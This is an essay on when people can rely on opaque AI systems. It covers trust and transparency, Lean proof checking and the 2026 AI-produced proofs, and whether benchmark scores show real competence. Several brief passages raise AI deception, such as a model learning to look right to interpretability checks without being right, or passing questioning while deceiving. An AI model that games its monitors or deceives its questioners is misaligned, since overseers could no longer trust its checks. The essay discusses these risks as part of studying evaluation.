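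Sullivan applies the idea to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on 76,214 patients, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. It was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult to predict. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." On Sullivan's view, Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but it can't explain why a particular patient develops it. A list of all the network's weights would not change that. If the list showed that the network relies heavily on a certain blood test, doctors would still not know whether the substance in the blood contributes to the illness, results from it, or only shows which patients other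 doctors were already worried about. They would need medical research to find out.

I think this is right about where most of the work lies, but Sullivan's comparison makes opacity look less important than it is.

Everyone who uses Schelling's model knows its rule, so they know which claim about the world needs evidence. With Deep Patient, researchers must first find out which features of a record the network relies on. Sullivan accepts part of this, conceding that people who knew only a model's inputs and outputs could understand very little with it. She also wants modellers to check that a network isn't relying on something like snow. In later work, she says that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, not its inner details. In Creel's terms, she asks for some functional transparency but doesn't need most of the structural kind.

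The comparison with Schelling is disputed. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing what produces them. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, says that higher stakes call for more outside evidence and more transparency.

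The argument applies to scientists who claim that an opaque model has taught them why something happens. It doesn't show that a hospital shouldn't rely on Deep Patient's predictions. A hospital may only need to know which patients to examine, and a good record on similar patients could justify using the model for that.

### Someone who can answer for the result

Koskinen bases a different argument on how scientists depend on one another. In a large research team, nobody has the expertise to check everything, so a biologist may have to accept a statistician's analysis without being able to follow it. Many philosophers, following Annette Baier, think this requires trust in a demanding sense, the kind that can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. A climber relies on a rope but can't be betrayed by it, because a rope has no obligations. The biologist trusts the statistician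 to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable trade-offs between risks.

Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, which is fine as long as somebody else does. People who cross a bridge are trusting its engineers. Koskinen argues that an opaque neural network has no such person behind it. Its developers can't fully grasp how it reaches its results, so they can't take full, informed responsibility for them. Scientists can only rely on the network, and their reliance is blind. Koskinen thinks computational reliabilism describes current practice well, but objects that it ignores the difference between trust and reliance and leaves out responsibility.

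One response is to treat a scientist and a network as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Some philosophers allow this only if the scientist can monitor the network, which she can't do if it is opaque. The philosopher Andy Clark does not require monitoring, but his view makes the scientist responsible for a process she can't follow.

Koskinen probably asks for more than science has usually had. Doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked, but its manufacturers could still answer for its purity and their claims about its effects. A laboratory could similarly answer for how it tested a network, what it uses the network for and how quickly it reports failures. This would be real accountability, even though nobody could explain each output. It is harder to see who answers for the trade-offs inside the network. A system that looks for tumours has to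 balance missed cancers against false alarms. Its developers can set the overall balance, but they may not know that it differs for some unusual group of patients. Koskinen's conclusion is also fairly modest. She argues that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI fits into the networks of trust in science, which doesn't imply that scientists should stop using it.

### Durán's objections to transparency

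Durán argues that explanations can't justify belief in an algorithm's output. Durán defines justifying an output through transparency as showing the path through the algorithm that led to it and having reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explaining one algorithm with another starts a regress. Suppose program A classifies skin lesions, and program P reports that A classified a mole by its size, shape and colour. The report is useful only if P describes A correctly, and P may have left out variables that matter. To find out, someone would have to explain P with a third program, which would need explaining in turn. Durán, in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, concludes that the regress leads to scepticism, because no belief can be established if it needs an endless series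 of justifications.

An obvious reply is to stop at a program simple enough for people to read, which Durán calls level-0 transparency. LIME is a program that explains other programs' predictions in this way. If a system diagnoses flu, LIME fits a simple formula to the system's responses to similar cases. The formula might count sneezing and a headache in favour of flu, and the absence of fatigue against it. A doctor can read this formula without a third program to explain it.

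But a readable formula can still be wrong about the system. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites a proof that some popular methods for scoring how much each input mattered can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The better reply is to test the explanation. If sneezing counts towards the diagnosis, deleting it from the record should make the system less confident of flu, and anyone can check this. Pfungst tested his account of Hans the same way, by suppressing his own head movements. Oh defends approximate explanations as long as researchers test them rigorously and are open about their limits.

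The chain of justification then ends in an observation instead of another program. This reply relies partly on the track-record view, since people come to believe an explanation because its predictions keep turning out right. But the track-record view has its own unfinished chain of justification, as Durán and Formanek admit.

Durán's other objection is that transparency is circular. *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos* calls this bootstrapping. The algorithm produces an output, and its own workings are then used as evidence that the output is right. Durán's example uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that count most towards a label. A researcher can make one map for the label "husky" and another for "transverse flute". Each map shows what supports its label, but neither gives a reason to prefer that label to the other.

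He is right that knowing how a system reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is true. The best response is to combine the explanation with knowledge from elsewhere. If a map shows that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, people who know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf have a reason to distrust it. If the map shows that it relies on the shape of the muzzle, they have some reason to trust it. This reasoning isn't circular, because the knowledge about wolves doesn't come from the classifier.

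The examination must also stay independent of training. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test and warns developers against training models directly on its results. A model trained this way could learn to look right internally without being right, so passing the examination would no longer be evidence that the model is right.

Durán anticipates the appeal to outside knowledge and replies that if this knowledge matters more than the algorithm's inner workings, the justification no longer rests on transparency. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks an explanation is enough by itself. But a person who thinks trust needs reasons can agree, and ask for an explanation as well as outside evidence and a good record.

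### People are opaque too

People trust one another even though human brains are also opaque. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* notes that some critics of calls for transparency consider human decision-makers and bureaucracies just as complex and mysterious as AI systems. Patients don't ask for a map of a surgeon's neurons, so it may be unfair to require the equivalent for an AI system.

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, develop this comparison in an article for Warwick Business School. A brain has around 100 billion neurons, and nobody can inspect their own or anyone else's. Instead, people ask each other for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and check for consistency over time. People often make up plausible reasons afterwards without realising it, so the method works because of the questioning rather than the honesty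 of the answers. Chater and Myers suggest questioning AI systems in the same way for as long as they are in use. They concede that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive its questioner.

They also acknowledge that trusting a person differs from trusting an AI system in an important way, because people share a psychology. When a surgeon has done an operation two hundred times, her colleagues can judge fairly well how she will cope with a slightly unusual patient, because they know how human skill carries over and what mistakes tired people make. They have no such knowledge of neural networks. A sticker can make an image classifier mistake a picture for a toaster, an error no radiologist would make with a scan. Shared psychology thus fills in some of what a record leaves out, though it depends on another record, everyone's long experience of other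 people. Users could in principle build up similar experience of AI systems, but companies replace their models every few months, while human nature stays much the same from year to year.

Accountability is a less complete answer. Koskinen accepts that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves, and says that scientists cope with this through documentation, criticism and peer review. But if a scientist can answer for a judgement whose causes she doesn't fully know, it is less clear why nobody could answer for a well-tested network. A difference remains in cases that nobody has tested. A surgeon who might lose her licence has a reason to be careful in them. A hospital that uses a network has a similar reason, but it can't make the network careful, and it may not know which cases call for care.

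No surgeon could give a complete account of how their own skill works, so the comparison with people counts against demanding one for a network. But it doesn't justify trusting a network in unfamiliar cases as readily as a surgeon. A hospital needs either to test the network more widely than it would test a surgeon, or to have enough of an explanation to know in which kinds of cases the network is likely to fail.

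## The view that outputs can be checked without explaining the system

A hospital could rely on an opaque neural network without testing it more widely or explaining how it works if someone could confirm each answer before a doctor acted on it. On the checking view, it wouldn't matter whether a confirmed answer came from a neural network or a lucky guess.

The view works best where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer. For very large numbers the difference is so great that online encryption depends on it, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Computer scientists call the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the class whose solutions it can check quickly NP. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but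 most researchers think they do, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check.

Many claims are not easy to check. If a system outputs a claim that no fast method exists for some calculation, nobody can confirm it by trying methods, because there are infinitely many. A proof makes such a claim checkable, since a reader can check it one step at a time. But readers get tired and miss errors, and AI systems now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so mathematicians increasingly use computers to check proofs.

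### How a computer checks a proof

The most widely discussed tool for this is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Mathematicians later adopted it, including Peter Scholze, who wanted to be sure one of his own proofs was right.

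Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, take a small theorem through the whole process. It says that the average of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as the square root of their product. Somebody first writes the statement in Lean, roughly like this:

`theorem means (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) : √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2`

Here x and y are real numbers, hx and hy label the assumptions that x and y are not negative, and the claim comes after the last colon.

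A model then writes the proof. It can start from the fact that (√x − √y)² ≥ 0, since the square of any real number is at least 0. Multiplying this out gives x − 2√x√y + y ≥ 0, so √x√y ≤ (x + y)/2. Since x and y are not negative, √x√y = √(xy), which completes the proof. The model writes these steps in the file as short commands, and Lean expands them into a full proof that includes every inference. A small program called the kernel then checks that each inference follows the rules of logic and that the last one reaches the statement.

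Whether the kernel accepts a step doesn't depend on the model's past record or how confident the model sounds. This makes checking better than relying on a track record when a model might be deceptive, because good behaviour in tests wouldn't help it get a false step past the kernel.

People still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the basic axioms of mathematics. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says Lean has a good track record but predicts that people will find some bugs in it. The checking view therefore still draws on the other two views. It moves most of the trust from an enormous network that nobody can explain to a small program that experts can read and that has its own track record.

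The most important thing to check is whether the formal statement says what its author meant, because Lean cannot tell.

| What is wrong with the file | How Lean responds |
|---|---|
| A step in the algebra is false | It rejects the proof |
| The proof has a gap, marked with the placeholder "sorry" | It accepts the file but gives a warning |
| The proof depends on an extra axiom that the writer added | It accepts the proof, and lists the axiom on request |
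| The statement covers only numbers that are at least 1 | It accepts the proof |
| The statement allows a negative number, provided x + y isn't negative | It accepts the proof, because it defines the square root of a negative number as 0 |

Anyone can spot an extra axiom in a formal proof by listing the axioms it depends on. Mintpath, in *p-neq-np-lean*, advertises a "machine-verified" proof that P and NP differ, but the proof depends on two added axioms, and the problem is still open. A theorem statement that is too narrow is harder to catch. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten target theorems from a collaborative project to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The project's website marked five as proved, but two of those covered only particular constants rather than the general claim.

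AI models can help with this comparison, but not yet dependably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged faithful were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol accepted none of the weaker statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the faithful ones.

A reader has to examine only the final statement and the definitions it uses. If Lean's kernel accepts the complete proof, a strange or pointless step in the middle can't make the theorem false. A mathematician may therefore need to read only a few pages of Lean to rely on a proof of tens of thousands of lines.

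### The proofs of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe how air, water and blood flow. The proof shows that a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under these equations, which had been an open question for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of around 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, then took another 17 hours to write it in the proof language Lean and check it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

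The exact statement of the theorem also matters. In it, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. This is one of the official forms of the problem, but someone who read only the headlines could easily think the proof covered a fluid with no outside force.

A Lean check also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this valid proof of a true claim, but the proof the chatbot had been given was still wrong.

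Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct. The mismatch matters mostly to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas, since they can't assume that Lean has checked the version they are reading.

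On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Leslie Valiant had proposed this in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, and Valiant conjectured that they can't do the same for the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

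Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound. For a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> for some positive constant c. A method counts as fast if it needs at most about n<sup>k</sup> operations for some fixed k, which equals 2<sup>k log n</sup> with logarithms to base 2. However large k is, c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually exceeds k log n, so no fast method of this kind exists.

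Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. No mathematician had checked the work when it came out, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean proof followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later and has about 440,000 lines, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

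Computers can also check proofs that people wrote long ago. Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to turn a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, as Udinmwen reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is a whole number above 2.

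A much longer proof concerns finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Mathematicians spent decades proving that they had a complete list. More than 100 authors wrote the proof, which fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one user thought it hopeless to get people to write the whole proof in Lean, and suggested the task as a challenge for AI. Stating the theorem is much easier, and van Doorn stated it in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019), using an extra axiom that let him leave out proofs.

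### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

In the 1970s, philosophers were already arguing about proofs that nobody could read. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map that would need five colours.

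Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a traditional proof. Mathematicians can go through all of a traditional proof, but nobody had gone through all of the computer's part. People believed the theorem partly because they believed the computer had worked properly, and their evidence for that was empirical, like a scientist's evidence that an instrument works. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was allowing a kind of experiment into mathematics.

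Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose results other Martians accept just because "Simon says" so. He thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, and that only good evidence of the computer's reliability could make it more respectable than an appeal to Simon.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way to check it, and that an argument can still be a proof if people can't survey it. He thought they could know the theorem was true if they had another good way to check the proof. Georges Gonthier provided one in 2005 by writing the whole proof, including the computer's part, for a proof checker similar to Lean.

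Teller's argument is stronger, at least about knowledge. If a language model output only the claim that VP and VNP differ, mathematicians would have to judge it by its record, as with Simon. The kernel removes the need to rely on the model's authority. Tymoczko is right that trust in the kernel is partly empirical, but so is a mathematician's trust in her own memory halfway through a long proof. The classification of finite simple groups already depended on similar trust, since few readers could have checked its 10,000 pages themselves. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, includes the roles of trust and consensus among the themes of the classification's history.

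Understanding a proof requires more than checking its steps. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a student he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. He knew the result was true in roughly the way a Lean user does. Someone who understands a proof can also say which idea makes it work and where else that idea might apply. For example, Fortnow could explain that the VP ≠ VNP proof doesn't provide a technique for separating P from NP, which he couldn't have learned from the kernel's verdict.

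The rules for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, show that researchers still want people to understand the results they publish. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* treats it as a problem that AI lets people solve important open questions without understanding the question, the field or the reasons for studying it. Authors may use language models, but must submit a video in which at least one author explains the paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper because the talk is poor. If researchers cared only about whether theorems were true, they would have little reason to reject a correct paper because its author couldn't explain it.

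The rules are also meant to control the number of submissions, so they are only partial evidence of what researchers value. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the STOC list for 2027 has 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. But the same concern appears in hiring. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a statement from a group of theorists who want universities to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand their own papers.

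Understanding can also come after the check. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in the field, among 712 papers that many readers found badly written. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several colleagues and help from GPT-6 Astra. She then gave two whiteboard talks about it, according to her husband, Scott Aaronson. Similarly, doctors knew that aspirin worked long before they knew how.

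### Tasks without a checker

Most tasks people give AI systems have no equivalent of the kernel. Programmers can test code, but the tests may miss a fault. Physicists can compare a prediction of how a ball will fall with a measurement. But if a model recommends one research project over another, people may have to spend a year on each to find out whether the recommendation was right, and even then they might disagree about which project was more valuable.

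Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied this kind of judgement in research on AI safety. They used a language model to write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their preferences agreed only 53% of the time before the discussion, and 68% of the time afterwards where they felt strongly confident. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements and pairs of proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

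The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55, while guessing would average 46. With so few pairs, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could account for their results.

The test may understate what both people and models can do. One reader of *TASTE*, writing on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had too little chance to think or look things up. More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with experts, who may all be wrong about a proposal. Lean can show that a proof is valid even if every expert doubts it, but no comparable procedure exists for a research plan.

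An unreliable checker is especially risky when a model makes many attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in every thousand tries. With a perfect checker, this low success rate hardly matters, because 5,000 independent tries have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>) of producing at least one correct answer, and the checker rejects all the wrong ones. But if the checker rejects only 99.9% of wrong answers, then out of a million tries it will accept about 1,000 correct answers and 999 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers will be wrong.

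The same calculation shows why verifying an output doesn't verify the system that produced it. A model that is wrong 999 times in a thousand can still produce a valid proof, so the proof establishes the theorem but not how often the model is right. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others, then moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising, and the finished proof contains no record of the failed attempts.

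Success on tasks with a checker also does not guarantee success on tasks without one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of work by AI agents, but scored near chance on TASTE. A model can even produce valid proofs without making progress on the problem it was given. Mickus and Petkevičius examined a session in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open problem and wrote 21 theorems that the kernel accepted. None of them brought the target closer to a proof, but a person had to notice this because the kernel could confirm only that each theorem was correct.

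## Whether success on tests shows the ability it seems to show

Since most tasks have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, people usually use test results to decide whether to rely on an AI system. A test score records behaviour on a sample of questions, but users care more about competence, because they will ask questions outside the sample. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says, perhaps while tired or distracted. A test score can overstate or understate competence. Clever Hans passed tests of arithmetic without being able to add, and a system that can do something may still fail a test of it because of how the test is set up.

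The three views of reliance first disagree about what a high test score shows. Someone who thinks a track record is enough will count the score as part of that record, provided that the test questions resemble real ones. Someone who thinks trust needs reasons will ask how the system got the score, because that determines which questions count as similar to those on the test. Someone who holds the checking view will care little about the score if a person can check every answer.

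### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, have the same difficulty when they are meant to measure reasoning or safety.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 specialists. They divided each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school-level word problems, and the metric is how many answers exactly match the correct one. A high score is good evidence of the phenomenon only if the task requires it and the metric measures it.

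About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

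Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more doubtful of it as a test of logical reasoning. A model might fail because it misread the question or made an arithmetic error, or succeed because it had seen the question in training. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, so they had probably seen some of the originals. The source of a benchmark's questions can also skew it. A benchmark that reuses questions from a school competition that doesn't allow calculators will contain mostly convenient numbers, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle less convenient ones.

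The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. When two specialists read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. If a test has poor construct validity, its score is weak evidence either way about whether a model has the ability. Researchers have also tested models on subjects whose content they know exactly, such as a street map, the law of gravity or the rules of chess.

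### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never received the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random wandering.

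All three networks did extremely well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and the shortest-route network found the shortest possible route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen before. A program that read the networks' internal activity could also identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. These results could easily be taken as evidence that the networks had formed an implicit world model, in this case a map of Manhattan.

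But checking one move at a time is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. They therefore propose two tests that check more than the next move.

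The first measure, compression, tests whether a network treats different routes to the same place as equivalent. Suppose a driver can reach corner D by going east and then north, or north and then east. The same moves should be possible from D either way. If the network allows a move west after one route but not the other, it is treating D as two different corners. The compression score is roughly the share of pairs of routes to the same place after which the network allows the same moves.

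The second test, distinction, measures whether a network tells different places apart. Suppose a driver at corner D or another corner, E, can only go north, but the choices one block later depend on which corner the driver started from.

| Next two moves | Possible from D | Possible from E | Network allows from D | Network allows from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | Yes | No | No | Yes |
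| North, west | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| North, east | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Two continuations are possible from D but not from E, and the network gets only one of them right, so its recall is 1/2. The network also treats two continuations as possible only from D, and one of those is wrong, so its precision is 1/2. A test of the next move alone would miss these errors, since north is correct at both corners.

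In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a different legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives their results. A perfect score for compression or distinction is 1.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per move | Valid routes, 10% chance |
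|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour per move, roughly a third of journeys would include at least one. About the same share failed, so it seems a single detour usually ruined a route.

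Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' directions implied. The map from the random-route network included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors alone could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

However, the random-route network was also the one that coped well with detours. Even with half of its moves replaced, 97% of its routes were valid. A system with an incoherent map can therefore still succeed in some new situations. The network had probably seen enough wrong turns in training to recover from them, whereas shortest routes contain almost none. It scored nearly perfectly on distinction and failed mostly on compression. A company that only wanted reliable directions could reasonably choose this network,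 but a geographer who used it to learn the street plan would be misled.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

The taxi tests examine a finished network doing the task it learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what a network can learn next. It starts from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. His law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r², where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

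The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe to test whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow several.

For the probe, the researchers made 100 small datasets, each pairing points on orbits with a number calculated from the planets' true positions, velocities and masses. They retrained a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then compared how the copies extrapolated to other orbits. If the original network had organised orbits by these physical quantities, the copies should have made similar predictions for physically similar cases. Instead, they often made similar predictions for very different cases and different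 predictions for very similar ones.

A more direct test gave the same result. They retrained the network to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple comparison method given the true physical quantities recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

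This could happen partly because Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of the simulation, so every planet followed an ellipse. A network that could only continue ellipses would have scored as well as one that used Newton's law, so training did not reward learning the law. Their tests on the board game Othello gave a similar result. When they took a network that had been rewarded only for legal moves and retrained it to reproduce the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

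Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, dispute how much the orbit result shows about this kind of network in general. The original training divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. When they also limited the network to the two most recent positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly. With 100 positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less well.

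So a network of this type can come to represent forces, at least in a simplified simulation. But the evidence comes from internal activity, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the retraining test. The networks with more positions, which had in effect fitted ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately, so an engineer choosing by score would have picked them over the networks that represented forces. That choice would be fine for predicting similar orbits, but not for cases where the planets leave their ellipses.

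### Chess against a hostile opponent

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on written chess games, varying the games and the training method, and deliberately looked for failures. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

The researchers then had each network play Black against a program that tried to make it break the rules. On every turn, the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against most of the 24 networks, this or another hostile strategy forced an illegal move in nearly every game.

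A network trained on 16 million human games was tested against a program that tried to make it play illegal moves. The program succeeded in only about 39% of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86% of games that began with 30 random legal moves by each player. Even against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, the network made an illegal move in 11% of games with familiar openings and about half of those with random ones. It had probably avoided illegal moves largely by steering games towards positions like those in its training data.

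One could object that the test is unfair because hardly anyone plays 30 random moves. That objection is reasonable for an app that plays ordinary games, and the app could simply check each move with a program that encodes the rules. This is the strongest case for the checking view. The objection is weaker against the claim that the network has learned the rules of chess, because the rules are the same in strange positions. A child who knows them can apply them there, even if she plays badly.

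The taxi, gravity and chess results all came from examining the networks' outputs, without explaining their inner workings, so better tests can expose a false impression of competence. But the researchers could design these tests only because they already had the street map, the law of gravity and the rules of chess. Nobody has the equivalent for a system that predicts schizophrenia from medical records, so without some idea of how it works, nobody can tell which cases would test it as detours tested the taxi model.

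The networks in these experiments were small, with between 86 million and 1.5 billion weights, and each was trained on only one kind of sequence. Today's leading models are much larger, were trained on text about Newton's law and the rules of chess, and can reason in writing before they answer, so they may fail in quite different ways.

Both studies by Vafa and colleagues included short tests of general language models that are now old. In the first, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually treated different further clues as possible for each set, and it scored only 0.21 on compression. In the second, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did poorly at filling in forces for five solar systems, given ten known values for each. The instructions didn't mention that the numbers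 were forces, and the researchers could not afford the full probe. The lasting result is therefore that a model can score even 99.9% on a test without having the ability the score seems to show. It is much less certain how often this happens with the models people now use.

### Models that can define a concept but not use it

Exams work for people partly because teachers know how people go wrong. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write haikus with the same mistake, so a few questions will expose it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

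"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a way of labeling every relevant example valid or invalid. It defines a keystone set as a smallest set of questions for which any human interpretation that is correct on the set is also correct everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if its interpretation is correct on the keystone set but not everywhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

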